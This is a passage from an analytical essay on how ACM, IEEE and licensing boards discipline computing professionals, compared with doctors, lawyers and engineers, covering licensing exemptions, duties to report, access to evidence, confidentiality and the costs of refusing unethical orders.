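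Two American societies show that IEEE could disclose more. The mechanical engineers' society ASME published a *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2016) reporting that a panel of three past presidents had found a member in breach of its conflict-of-interest rules, and citing the exact provisions. The American Physical Society goes further and publishes yearly totals. According to its *2025 Ethics Report*, complaints rose from 17 to 33 in 2025, while formal harassment complaints fell below the seven recorded in 2024.

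APS has about 50,000 members, so this is roughly 0.7 complaints per 1,000, about three times the combined rate of ACM's harassment and code complaints. APS attributes the rise to a stronger culture of speaking up. That may be right, but more misconduct would also produce more complaints. IEEE members have no comparable totals to examine.

### Harm from products built at work

At least one society has punished a member for harm caused by their work. The American Society of Civil Engineers suspended Jack Gillum over the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, though it did not have to establish the facts itself.

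The published ACM and IEEE cases concern peer review, authorship, citations and harassment. As an example of a code violation, ACM's disclosure committee gave a conflict of interest at a venue that ACM does not run.

ACM's rules would allow a case about a product, because members are expected to follow the code in all their professional activities. But ACM can decline a complaint when another organisation has a more substantial interest in it, and an employer, regulator or court nearly always has such an interest in a commercial product. Even if ACM couldn't decline complaints on this ground, it receives so few that cases about products would still be rare.

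The absence of published cases about products is fairly strong evidence that IEEE has handled none under its present reporting rules, because its reporting line would turn such a complaint away. It is weaker evidence for earlier decades, when IEEE's procedures were different, and for ACM. At two to five code investigations a year, ACM would have run between 10 and 25 from 2018 to early 2023, and it has explained very few of them in public. One or two could have concerned a product without outsiders knowing.

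A penalty over a notorious product would be hard to keep secret, however. ACM's disclosure committee complained that word of cases can spread even when ACM tells only the people directly involved. So it seems likely that neither society has punished anyone over a well-known product failure. Penalties over obscure products are easier to miss, but it is quite possible that neither society has ever punished anyone over any product.

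ACM could show how often it enforces its code without naming anyone. The disclosure committee's 2023 draft policy would have required ACM to publish yearly totals for each category of complaint. For every violation above the minor level, ACM would also have published the type of conduct, the rough date, the venue and the policy broken. The society's lawyers thought these wider disclosures carried a significant risk of defamation claims, but yearly totals don't identify anyone, and ACM already publishes them for plagiarism.

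## Who can be disciplined: licences, membership and exemptions

ACM can enforce its code of ethics only against its members, and most programmers have never joined. Licensing boards have much stronger authority, but many states exempt a large share of engineers from licensing.

### Compulsory licences and optional membership

Treating patients or representing clients in court without a licence is illegal throughout the United States, so a doctor cannot escape the medical board's authority and keep practising. New York's courts disbar a lawyer who resigns while under investigation, and a doctor who surrenders a licence during an investigation can no longer practise in that state.

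Even compulsory licensing leaves some people and organisations outside professional discipline. A hospital executive who pushes doctors to see too many patients may hold no licence. Most American states discipline lawyers but not law firms, though New York and New Jersey allow discipline of both.

A professional society has power over its members only while they choose to belong. Suppose a programmer at a medical device company belongs to ACM, and a colleague complains that she knowingly shipped an unsafe infusion pump. She can stop paying her dues without affecting her job. Under the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*, her membership lapses 15 days after the payment date, and she can restore it within a year by paying what she owes.

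### Resigning in the middle of a case

Neither ACM nor IEEE has a published rule that clearly stops members from avoiding discipline by resigning. The 2022 edition of IEEE's bylaws allows a member "in good standing" to resign by writing to the society's secretary. Its provisions on resignation and misconduct include no rule for members who resign while a complaint is open. "Good standing" might exclude a member under investigation, but in most societies it means only that a member has paid their dues.

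Under the same bylaws, a member who expects to be expelled is better off resigning. An expelled member can return only with two-thirds of the directors' votes, while a member who resigned needs approval from the committee that handles ordinary admissions and must pay the current dues.

ACM's 2022 enforcement procedure had no rule on resignation either. It gave only members the privileges of an accused person, such as a hearing before the council, so someone who resigned could lose the right to be heard while ACM continued the case. ACM updated the procedure in March 2024, so this may have changed.

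A member who resigns avoids expulsion but not most of ACM's other penalties. According to SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, these include bans on publishing, reviewing, volunteering and attending events, some of them for life. ACM can enforce such bans against anyone because it runs the venues. Tao Li would have gained almost nothing by resigning before ACM expelled him, since his publication ban applies to non-members too. The infusion pump programmer, who never publishes, would avoid ACM's penalties entirely by resigning.

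Other societies have a short rule that lets them pursue a complaint after a member leaves. Under Rule 33 of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), members agree that a complaint received during their membership can continue after that membership ends for any reason. Under IET guidance, those deciding whether to continue should weigh the seriousness of the allegation, the member's professional registration, and the cost to the IET. Registration matters because a Chartered Engineer could still lose that title.

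ACPE, an American association for the training of chaplains, goes further and can delay a resignation until it has resolved the complaint. It bars former members from rejoining until they have served any penalty. It drops complaints that arrive a year or more after the person left, so an offender can avoid discipline by leaving if nobody complains within a year.

ACM and IEEE could easily copy either rule, but the gain would be modest. A finding against someone who has already left has an effect only if an employer or another society takes notice of it, and ACM and IEEE keep most cases confidential.

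### Why IEEE's power follows its own activities

IEEE no longer limits discipline to its members. An older edition of its policies allowed complaints only against members, and only from a member in good standing, who had to send a notarised affidavit by traceable mail. Now anyone can complain against a member, or against a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity.

IEEE's misconduct rules cover some people from industry who never joined IEEE. Companies send engineers to the meetings where IEEE writes technical standards, and the slides for attendees in IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior Individual Method* state that the rules apply to members and non-members alike.

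IEEE membership no longer counts for much, because *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* states that "membership alone does not create jurisdiction for review". A report must also concern something that has already happened, which rules out warnings about an unreleased product. The bylaws are broader and make any material violation of the code of ethics grounds for discipline, whether or not it happens at an IEEE event. In practice, the narrower rule probably determines which complaints go forward, because IEEE applies it when a complaint arrives.

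### The industrial exemption

American engineers can also be exempt from compulsory licensing. Wyoming passed the first state licensing law for engineers in 1907, after its state engineer found unqualified people drawing up the maps for water-rights applications. By about 1950 every state had such a law. Manufacturers, utilities and other large employers did not want the state licensing their staff, and many states exempted those staff, mostly from the 1940s onwards. The usual justification is that the employer supervises the work and pays for defective products, whereas a homeowner who hires an engineer directly has no such protection.

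Section 6747 of California's Business and Professions Code broadly exempts engineers in industry from licensing. It covers the employees of any "manufacturing, mining, public utility, research and development, or other industrial corporation", as long as their work relates to the company's own products, systems or services. Civil engineering is the main exception. An engineer who designs a car's brakes for its manufacturer needs neither a licence nor a licensed supervisor, but one who designs a bridge for a public agency needs one or the other.

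The usual estimate is that about one American engineer in five holds a licence. Nearly half a million engineers are licensed in their home state, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 1.7 million working engineers, which gives a share of roughly 30%, or just under. That share is too high because some licence holders have retired or become managers or professors, whom the bureau counts elsewhere. The bureau also counts software developers separately, and including them would cut the share to about 15%.

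The engineering boards' already low disciplinary rates are per licensee, so they leave out most working engineers, including those who designed Volkswagen's emissions software and Boeing's flight-control software. If boards discipline 0.2 per 1,000 licensees a year, that is about 0.04 per 1,000 engineers overall. An exempt engineer can choose to get a licence, but if a board revoked it, the engineer could keep doing the same job.

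States occasionally narrow the exemption after a disaster. In September 2018, high-pressure gas entered low-pressure pipes in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, where a utility was replacing old mains. The fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the utility's plan did not account for the sensors that controlled the pressure, and that no licensed engineer had reviewed the plan, because Massachusetts law exempted utilities. Within months, Massachusetts began requiring a licensed engineer to approve gas work. The board also urged 31 other states to remove their exemptions for such projects.

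The Merrimack Valley case is a fair argument against the exemption, but a licence requirement might not have prevented the explosions. Licensed engineers designed the Hyatt Regency walkways and the Florida International University bridge, which both collapsed. A licence requirement more reliably ensures that one identifiable person had to approve the plan and can be disciplined for approving it carelessly.

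### Licensing software engineers

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. No exam for the field existed, so the state board let experienced applicants qualify without one. Donald Bagert, a professor at Texas Tech University, was the first to qualify this way.

ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, resolving that it was premature and would do little for the quality and reliability of software. In 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society that included defining the field's body of knowledge, because it thought the work had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM argued that states had developed the licence with civil engineers in mind, that it suited software work badly, and that it would give the public false assurance of competence. It also expected the rules to shut out many of the best practitioners. The exam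 that American engineers take early in their careers then covered subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few computer science graduates had studied.

IEEE was more supportive of licensing. The older edition of its policies "strongly encourages" American members to pursue an engineering licence, though this policy was not specific to software.

Supporters of licensing kept working on a national exam for software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams that state boards use, introduced one in April 2013 after ten state boards asked for it. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, though the United States had well over a million software developers. In 2018 NCEES announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019.

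Hardly any software engineers needed a licence, so the low uptake doesn't show that they rejected licensing. Texas created the licence, but its exemption for companies' own products expressly includes computer software, so the state did not require a licence of the people who write most commercial software. Candidates normally also needed several years of experience, preferably under a licensed engineer, and few software teams had one. The 81 candidates show that very few people will sit a hard exam for an optional credential, but they are little evidence of how a compulsory licence would work.

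### Who may use the title "software engineer"

Canada's provinces protect the title "engineer", and their regulators have spent years in dispute with the software industry. In the late 1990s, the national council of engineering regulators sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for using "engineering" in the name of a software programme. Quebec's regulator prosecuted Microsoft for awarding the title "Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer" to people without a licence. A court convicted the company in 2004 and fined it C$1,000.

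The largest recent dispute was in Alberta, where the province's regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop the software company Jobber from using "software engineer" in job titles. In 2022 more than 30 technology executives complained to the premier that the rule made it harder to compete for staff with companies elsewhere, where the title is common. A judge ruled against APEGA in November 2023, finding that Jobber's staff were not practising engineering and did not suggest that they held licences. The province changed its law soon afterwards to allow the title.

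American boards also face limits on policing titles. Oregon's board fined Mats Järlström, who has an engineering degree but no licence, $500 after he sent it criticism of traffic-light timing and called himself an engineer. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that the state's restriction on the word "engineer" violated his right to free speech.

Protecting the title "engineer" does little to bring more people under professional discipline, because a company can call its software engineers "developers" without changing their work. It does stop people from passing themselves off as licensed, which helps anyone hiring an engineer to check a house. But most of Ontario's unlicensed-practice files concern only the use of a title, so regulators may be putting more effort into protecting the word than the harm justifies.

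### The case for and against a software licence

The strongest argument for a licence is that software can kill people. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Its software, written by a single programmer, had serious faults, and the manufacturer had removed hardware interlocks present on earlier models. David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist who had also worked as an engineer, argued that people who write such software should meet the same standards as other engineers. Ontario's regulator began accepting software practitioners around the same time as Texas.

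Opponents reply that a licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. Medical schools largely agree on what a new doctor must know, while software engineers still disagree about basic methods. This objection was stronger in 2000 than it is now, because the IEEE Computer Society has since published several editions of a guide to the field's knowledge and NCEES has written an exam. But there is little evidence on whether people who pass such an exam write safer software.

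Licensing also restricts entry, and many good programmers have no engineering degree, or no degree at all. The restriction might raise the price of software without making most of it safer, since most software can't injure anyone. Software also crosses borders easily. A state can require a licensed engineer to approve a bridge built there, but it can't easily require the same for code that a team in four countries wrote and updates every week.

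These objections apply most strongly to licensing everyone who writes software. Engineering law has never required a licence of everyone who does engineering work. A firm that designs bridges can employ many unlicensed people if a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the result. A similar rule for software would require a licence only of the person who approves, for instance, the control software in a radiation machine. A state or national regulator could enforce it where the machine is used. ACM's worry about false assurance would remain. Neither Texas nor NCEES tested this version, because companies' own products were exempt and nobody had to sign off on them.

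### Extending the codes to people who never joined

Computing has no licence, so the societies' codes are its main professional rules, but they bind few people. Wolf and Flick, who both help run ACM's ethics committee, with Wolf as chair, estimate the number in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (2024). They add ACM's roughly 100,000 members to the 375,000 "community members" that the IEEE Computer Society claims, and conclude that the two societies represent at most half a million computing professionals. Some people belong to both, so the number is probably lower. Common estimates of the world's software developers start at about 27 million, which would put the codes' reach at under 2%.

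Wolf and Flick also doubt that all these members know about the codes. ACM puts its code on the membership application page, but they found no mention of a code of ethics on the IEEE Computer Society's landing page or "about" page.

The societies could reach more people by applying their codes to everyone who publishes in their journals. Authors would learn what the codes require, and the societies could punish violations by withdrawing the chance to publish, which academics badly need. Wolf and Flick concede that this would cover only some computing professionals.

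ACM could easily make agreeing to its code of ethics a condition of publication, since authors already accept its publication policies when they submit a paper. It is less clear how far that consent would extend. An author who agreed to the code in 2026 to publish a paper on databases might object if ACM judged a product they built in 2029. If ACM applied the code only to conduct connected with the paper, the condition would add little to the existing rules on plagiarism and peer review.

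The idea also suits universities better than companies. It would not cover programmers who never publish, and a company researcher who lost the right to publish with ACM could usually keep their job. Its reach would be especially limited among AI developers, because separate organisations run the largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and AI companies release much of their work on their own websites. If complaints rose with the number of people covered, ACM would also need more than volunteers to investigate them.

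Companies are the other gap. Wolf and Flick imagine ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendation system and ask who would conduct the interviews, whether employees could speak without fear, and what penalty would make sense. ACM could publicly criticise the company, but large technology companies pay for many of its conferences, and Wolf and Flick worry that sponsors would face less scrutiny than others. They suggest a "name and praise" system instead, in which companies that join a society commit to ethical standards and the society recognises those that keep to them. Praise would avoid the problem of retaliation, but it would do nothing about a company that ignores the standards, and sponsors could still expect favourable treatment.

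ACM has moved slowly on applying its code to non-members. Wolf's report to June 2024 lists a project on this, begun in June 2023, as "continuing", with its $5,000 budget spent. The code addresses all computing professionals, but ACM's bylaws require a commitment to ethical conduct only from members, members of its special interest groups, and people who receive an award from ACM or one of those groups. Only the award winners can already be bound by the code without joining anything. An institution can also join, but it nominates one person to be a member, and the code's duties probably fall on that person, not the institution.

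ACM has power over non-members under its other rules. Its *Code of Conduct* explicitly allows it to penalise anyone for harassment at its events, and it can also penalise any author for plagiarism. Its new Appeals Committee hears appeals from "persons who have been sanctioned" under any of its three sets of rules, and does not require them to be members. This is fairer than the 2022 procedure and would make it easier to apply the code of ethics to non-members later.

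The Association for Information Systems (AIS), a society for business-school researchers and others who study how organisations use computing, binds its members to an adapted version of the ACM code. According to AIS, its council renamed this version in December 2023 without changing the content. A member who breaks the rules answers to AIS, and can leave it as easily as an ACM member can leave ACM.

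## How breaches come to light and are proved

A disciplinary body can act only on breaches that it learns about and can prove. Medical and legal regulators learn of most breaches from patients and clients. People harmed by software often cannot tell that software caused the harm, let alone who wrote it. If a computing society receives a complaint about a product, it cannot make the company hand over documents.

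### Who notices a breach

Most complaints about lawyers come from clients. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *ARDC Releases 2024 Annual Report*, the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) received 4,706 requests for investigation in 2024. That is about 49 for every 1,000 lawyers on the state's roll. In 2025, 45% of allegations to the ARDC concerned neglect, incompetence or poor communication. Clients can notice most of these problems without legal training, such as when a lawyer misses a deadline or doesn't return a call.

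In 2025, 65% of the cases that the ARDC prosecuted involved dishonesty and 31% involved a crime, although only 7% of allegations concerned fraud or deception. Clients bring far more complaints than the commission could prosecute, and it takes forward the serious ones that it can prove. In Ohio, authorities opened investigations into 3,537 of the 4,306 grievances they received in 2025, but the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct received only 44 new formal complaints.

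Patients and their families also make most complaints about doctors, but they see less of what went wrong. Hospitals, prosecutors and other boards complain less often but usually have records to support their allegations. Engineering boards receive complaints from building officials, clients and rival firms.

City managers, like programmers, need no licence. Their voluntary society, ICMA (2025), completed 32 ethics reviews in its 2025 fiscal year and penalised ten members. According to ICMA's account of its latest rule changes, it receives 50 to 70 complaints a year. With about 13,000 members, that is four or five per 1,000, at least 40 times the rate of complaints under ACM's code. A city manager is a named official whose decisions appear in public records and local newspapers. This visibility has a drawback, since ICMA thinks people increasingly use ethics complaints as a political weapon.

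ACM also receives many complaints under its publication rules, because copied text, like a city manager's decisions, is easy to see. It received 82 publication complaints in fiscal 2025. Five concerned papers it had not published, and its policy forbids it to investigate those.

Software harms come to light differently, as the British Post Office's Horizon system shows. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, most of them on evidence from Horizon. The victims knew something was wrong but could not inspect the software, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem, so each case looked like one person's dishonesty. Journalists and the victims' own campaign connected the cases, without the involvement of any professional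 body.

### The duty to report a colleague

Mandatory reporting rules require professionals to report colleagues' breaches because victims cannot always see them. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 8.3, a lawyer who knows of another lawyer's violation, rather than merely suspecting it, must report it if it raises "a substantial question" about that lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness. The rule exempts information that a lawyer must keep confidential for a client.

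The best-known enforcement of a lawyer's duty to report another lawyer's misconduct is the Illinois Supreme Court's *In re James H. Himmel* (1988). Tammy Forsberg's first lawyer, John Casey, had kept her share of a motorcycle-accident settlement, and she hired James Himmel to get it back. Himmel negotiated an agreement in which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal, civil or disciplinary action against him. Casey did not pay as agreed, so Himmel sued him and won a judgment. Himmel took no fee and never reported Casey.

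The hearing board recommended a reprimand for Himmel and the review board recommended dismissing the case, according to *The Lawyer's Duty to Report Ethical Violations* (1989). The Illinois Supreme Court instead suspended him for a year. Himmel argued that Forsberg had told him not to pursue Casey and had complained to the commission herself. The court held that a client's actions do not relieve a lawyer of the duty to report. It also pointed to the harm Casey could do to other clients while he went unreported.

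Reports from Illinois lawyers rose sharply after the Himmel decision, and two decades later the commission was still receiving several hundred a year. The state's lawyers began using "Himmel" as a verb, according to the Illinois Courts. Of the 4,083 calls to the commission's ethics line in 2018, 288 were about when a lawyer must report another lawyer. That suggests the duty still worries lawyers, although some callers may have been looking for a reason not to report.

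Himmel's case would probably have ended differently under the association's model rule. Illinois exempted only privileged information, and Forsberg had discussed the matter with other people present, which removed the privilege. The model rule exempts nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, unless the client consents to a report. In states that follow it, the lawyer who knows most about a colleague's theft often has no duty to report it.

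Discipline for silence alone remains rare and can be mild. In 1994 a dying former prosecutor in New Orleans told his friend Michael Riehlmann, also a lawyer, that he had hidden blood evidence in a robbery case. The defendant, John Thompson, was on death row for a separate murder, partly because of the robbery conviction. Riehlmann came forward in 1999, after an investigator had found the laboratory report on the blood weeks before Thompson's execution date. The Louisiana Supreme Court gave Riehlmann a public reprimand in 2005. This was a lighter penalty than Himmel's, although Riehlmann's silence could have led to Thompson's execution and Himmel had helped a client recover stolen money.

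Computing has a much weaker duty to report breaches. Under ACM's code, members who recognise a breach "should consider reporting" it to ACM, so a member could not be disciplined for considering it and deciding against it.

### Whether doctors report each other

Surveys show that professionals often don't follow a duty to report. In a survey of 1,662 American doctors by Campbell, Regan and colleagues (*Professionalism in Medicine*, 2007), 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered such a colleague had not reported the person.

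DesRoches, Rao and colleagues ran a second survey in 2009, published as *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (2010), and 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors responded. Of these, 309 (17%) had direct knowledge of an incompetent colleague where they worked, and two-thirds of the 309 had reported the colleague. Among the 309, the most common reason for not reporting was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%). Other reasons were the belief that nothing would happen (15%) and fear of retribution (12%).

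The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often doctors report to licensing boards, because doctors described their own behaviour and reports to a hospital or clinic also counted. Several respondents may also have known of the same incompetent doctor, so the 17% can't be converted into a number of incompetent doctors. Both surveys are old, so they can't show whether doctors have become more willing to report since. They are still fairly good evidence that a duty to report, by itself, leaves a third or more of known cases unreported, even when nearly everyone in the profession accepts it.

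One reason doctors gave, the belief that someone else is handling the problem, is likely to be more common in a team of 200 programmers than in a surgical department, because more people could be handling it.

### Powers to get evidence

Lawyers' disciplinary bodies can subpoena documents and witnesses. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who ignores a lawful demand for information commits a separate breach. But the US Supreme Court held in *Spevack v. Klein* (1967) that states cannot disbar a lawyer for invoking the right against self-incrimination. Medical boards can demand patients' records, and federal privacy law allows hospitals to hand them over. Engineering boards have subpoena powers in most states.

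Paid staff use these powers. An investigator can spend months on one lawyer's bank statements, and a medical board can hire a specialist to review a surgeon's files.

The standard of proof seems to matter less than access to evidence. Most American medical boards need to show only that a breach is more likely than not, while some, including California's, must meet the higher "clear and convincing" standard. England's tribunal for solicitors required proof beyond reasonable doubt until November 2019, when it changed to the balance of probabilities. Strike-offs and suspensions nevertheless fell by almost half between 2017/18 and 2023/24. The comparison is weak because the regulator was opening far fewer investigations by then, but the lower standard clearly didn't produce a large increase in penalties.

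Evidence about software usually belongs to the company that made it. In the lawsuit that exposed Horizon's faults, 555 claimants sought Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. The log showed that Fujitsu had recorded bugs for years. In December 2019 a judge ruled that Horizon could create false shortfalls. The claimants could hardly have proved this without the court's power to order disclosure of documents.

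Trade secrecy is a smaller obstacle for a court than for a professional society such as ACM, which cannot order a company to show its code. In American lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, a court let the plaintiffs' experts read the engine-control code in a secure room. An Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in 2013.

Confidentiality agreements stop employees from supplying information the company withholds. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This could cover a report to a state engineering board but not one to ACM, since ACM isn't part of the government and a breach of its code may not be illegal. A programmer who sent ACM a company's test results could therefore be sued, even if the results showed that a product was dangerous.

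### Tying one person to a team's decision

Professional discipline requires identifying who is to blame for a defect, which proof of the defect alone doesn't do. The jury in Oklahoma held Toyota liable without having to decide which programmer had done what. In a large project, many people contribute to a fault without any of them choosing it. One person writes the code, another reviews it, a tester reports a problem, and a manager decides that the release can't wait.

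Engineers' seals solve this for buildings, as Jack Gillum's did after the Hyatt Regency collapse.

Software companies often have better records of individual work than hospitals or law firms. Version-control systems, which store every change to a program, log who wrote each line and when, and usually who approved it. An investigator with access could trace a faulty calculation to its author within minutes. But the log may not show who knew the fault was dangerous or who decided to release the product anyway. Those decisions are made in meetings and messages, which supplied the evidence against Volkswagen's engineers.

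Blaming the code's author can also be unfair. A junior programmer may have written the faulty line after a manager cut testing time, but a disciplinary body that can see only the code would punish the programmer. If nobody had a duty to approve the release personally, the manager might not have broken any rule.

### How ACM handles a complaint

In the earlier example, a programmer knowingly shipped an unsafe infusion pump. Here she is still an ACM member, and a colleague complains to ACM about her. The steps below come from ACM's 2022 procedure, which ACM has since revised.

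The first obstacle is the time limit on complaints. ACM's 180 days run from the alleged breach, but a fault in a pump may not injure anyone for years. The Hyatt Regency walkways fell about two years after the design change that led to their collapse. American estate agents also have a 180-day limit, but it starts only when the complainant could reasonably have known the facts, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Ethics Hearing Checklist with Administrative Time Frames*. That rule would suit product failures much better. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can waive the limit, but the colleague has no right to a waiver.

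The chair may then decline the complaint because the pump's manufacturer or a regulator has more at stake. At any point ACM can offer the programmer a remedy, such as counselling. If she accepts, the case ends and stays confidential.

Otherwise a preliminary inquiry follows, which ACM aims to finish within six months. ACM staff or ethics committee members may interview people, read documents that people volunteer and consult experts who belong to ACM, but nobody has to answer questions. Wolf lists a budget of $0 for investigating complaints in the year to June 2024, and volunteers form a new subcommittee for each case. ACM does pay outside investigators for harassment complaints, according to SIGCHI, and it hired some for the Tao Li case. Most of the evidence in that case was also in conference reviewing records that ACM and IEEE could access, whereas the manufacturer holds the evidence about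 the pump.

The inquiry ends with a written recommendation to the chair, who decides with ACM's chief executive whether the programmer broke the code. The chair also screens the complaint and leads the subcommittee. Lawyers' discipline usually separates these three jobs. A programmer who disputes the remedy can have a hearing.

At the hearing, either a panel of three council members or the whole council decides whether the breach probably happened and whether it "demonstrates lack of integrity or other reasonable cause for remedial action", then chooses the penalty. A panel needs two votes out of three. The full council votes by secret ballot and needs three-quarters of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the programmer, which gives her a reason to refuse the panel.

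ACM expects everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential, and a breach of confidentiality may itself violate the code. After the case closes, ACM tells participants to destroy their copies of the documents and keeps its own for seven years. Confidentiality protects a programmer who did nothing wrong, but it puts the colleague who complained in an awkward position. The same code says that members should report risks that might cause harm, yet a public warning that mentioned the complaint could break ACM's rules. ACM can disclose information for safety reasons, but it doesn't have to.

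### ACM's debate about publishing findings

ACM members have complained about its secrecy rules. At a November 2023 meeting, a participant said that three young researchers had filed an ethics complaint about an ACM fellow, and that the ethics committee handled it but forbade them to share the outcome (*SIG Governing Board Meeting*, 2023). Yannis Ioannidis, ACM's president, replied that naming people who had been punished could have ethical and legal consequences. In publication cases, ACM similarly asks both sides to keep the result and the existence of the investigation confidential (*Confidentiality Policy*).

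ACM's draft disclosure policy of 2023 would have loosened confidentiality by letting ACM tell a person's employer and the leaders of the affected research community about any violation above a minor one. Communications of the ACM gave the argument for the change, which was that people are more willing to report misconduct when they can see that reports lead to action. The doctors who stayed silent because they thought nothing would happen support that argument. The argument against was that public records follow people long after they have changed, and that suspicion of an investigation had already damaged some careers.

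The law firm that warned ACM about defamation claims saw no duty to name known harassers and thought ACM's existing rules already allowed disclosure in cases of serious harm. The risk of defamation claims remained even without names, because people familiar with a case might work out whom a description referred to. In ACM's online discussion of the draft, one commenter wanted to delete a clause allowing exceptions to the policy, partly because of this risk.

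The warning was reasonable because, although truth is a defence to defamation, ACM would have to prove its finding in court with evidence it had gathered without a subpoena. Licensing boards publish more freely because the law usually shields their proceedings from such lawsuits. Most professional societies have only a weaker protection for statements to their own members.

ACM does not appear to have adopted the draft. It had planned to take unresolved issues to its council in June 2023, and Wolf lists the ethics committee's work on the policy as ending in March 2024. According to ACM's *SGB Meeting* (2024), by November 2024 ACM had a narrower plan to publish yearly totals for harassment and code violations, with anonymised examples, and to have a new task force look at how it handles violations. ICMA, which is about an eighth of ACM's size, already does something similar. Its 2025 report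 describes the conduct behind each sanction, although nine of the ten sanctions were private censures.

### Precise and broad rules

Even with good evidence, a finding depends on what the rule forbids. These three rules require very different kinds of proof:

| Rule | Wording | What the investigator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Client money (American Bar Association, Model Rule 1.15) | Hold it "separate from the lawyer's own property" | The money was the client's, and the lawyer mixed it with their own |
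| Medical negligence (most state statutes) | Varies; usually care below the accepted standard | What a competent doctor would have done, and that this doctor did less |
| Harm from computing (ACM code, 1.2) | "Avoid harm" | Harm occurred, this member caused it, and it was unjustified |

Bank statements can settle the first case, and the lawyer's intentions affect only the penalty. Under the third rule, nearly everything is open to argument. ACM defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". An infusion pump can injure some patients and still save more patients than the pump it replaced. The programmer could argue that the harm was justified, that she could not have foreseen it, or that her manager made the decision to ship. It would be hard to get three-quarters of a council to agree on all of these points. The lack of a clear standard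 helped to undo the findings against John Yoo and Jay Bybee, and "avoid harm" is much vaguer than the rules on legal advice.

ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and did not write this part of it mainly to punish people. A broad principle is more useful advice for a programmer deciding what to build than a list of prohibitions that will soon be out of date.

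Broad rules can still support findings when a profession agrees on what good work is. Saver found that negligence or incompetence was the most common ground in medical proceedings, even though "the accepted standard of care" is an imprecise phrase. Boards can enforce that standard because other doctors will testify about how they would have treated the patient. The Missouri board could find gross negligence in the Hyatt Regency case because any structural engineer would have calculated the load on the connection.

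Some kinds of software have comparable standards. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, generally follow an international standard, IEC 62304, on how to develop and test their software. It would be far easier to prove that a programmer had skipped a test this standard required than that she had failed to avoid harm. Most software has no such standard, and where experts disagree about basic methods, an accused programmer can usually find an expert who would have done the same.

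Precise rules catch people who break them carelessly but can miss those who plan around them, as when Thomas Girardi practiced law for decades without being disciplined. The rules also have to exist before the harm occurs, and nobody had written one against relying on a single sensor when Boeing's engineers designed the 737 MAX's software.

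## Penalties for breach and protection for those who refuse

An employee whose manager asks for something the code of ethics forbids may be penalised for obeying or fired for refusing. Losing a licence can be worse for a doctor than losing a job, but losing membership of a professional society is almost never worse for a programmer than being fired. IEEE once ran a service to help members who refused, but closed it after a year.

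### The cost of obeying and the cost of refusing

An employee who cared only about money would refuse when

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty > chance of dismissal × cost of dismissal

Suppose the owner of a pain clinic tells a doctor to prescribe opioids to patients who don't need them. Suppose also that the programmer in the infusion pump example, an ACM member, has a manager who tells her to ship the pump despite a failed test. These numbers are only illustrative:

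| | Doctor | ACM member |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty for obeying | 5% | 1% |
| Cost of the penalty | $2,000,000 (licence) | $1,000 (membership) |
| Expected cost of obeying | $100,000 | $10 |
| Chance of dismissal for refusing | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of dismissal | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected cost of refusing | $30,000 | $15,000 |

The doctor does better by refusing and the programmer by obeying. If the chance of a penalty were below 1.5%, the doctor would also do better to obey. Nobody knows the true chance, but it could well be lower than that for a single bad prescription, which a board may never hear about.

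Better detection would not change the programmer's decision. Even if ACM caught every breach, obeying would cost her $1,000 and refusing $15,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to cost her $1.5 million to match the expected cost of refusing. That is nearly as much as the doctor's licence is worth.

Losses from dismissal may be larger than those in the table. Walter Elden, an engineer who later served on IEEE's Member Conduct Committee, left the defence company Martin Marietta in 1974 after managers told him to resign or be dismissed. They cited missed schedules, but he believes the reason was his campaigning on professional ethics. By his account on ETHW, he took nearly a year to return to full employment, and then accepted a lower position.

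### What the sum leaves out

Conscience is the biggest omission from this account. Many people refuse because the request is wrong, whatever the consequences for themselves. A penalty can weaken that motive. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended, apparently because parents had come to see the fine as a price. A token penalty for breaking a code of ethics might weaken conscience in the same way, though expulsion from a professional society probably carries more shame than a small fine.

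Reputation can work in either direction. Colleagues may respect someone who refuses, but future employers may see a troublemaker.

Habit matters because many breaches involve no deliberate choice. An engineer who has always calculated the load on a connection does it without thinking about the licensing board. Bad habits seem to start early. Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 disciplined American doctors with 469 other graduates of the same schools, and found that the odds of having behaved unprofessionally in medical school were about three times as high for the disciplined doctors.

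The sum also leaves out timing. Dismissal can come the same week as a refusal, while the Missouri board took four and a half years to revoke the licences of the Hyatt Regency engineers. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a penalty five years away counts almost 40% less than an immediate one.

### Whether penalties deter or reform

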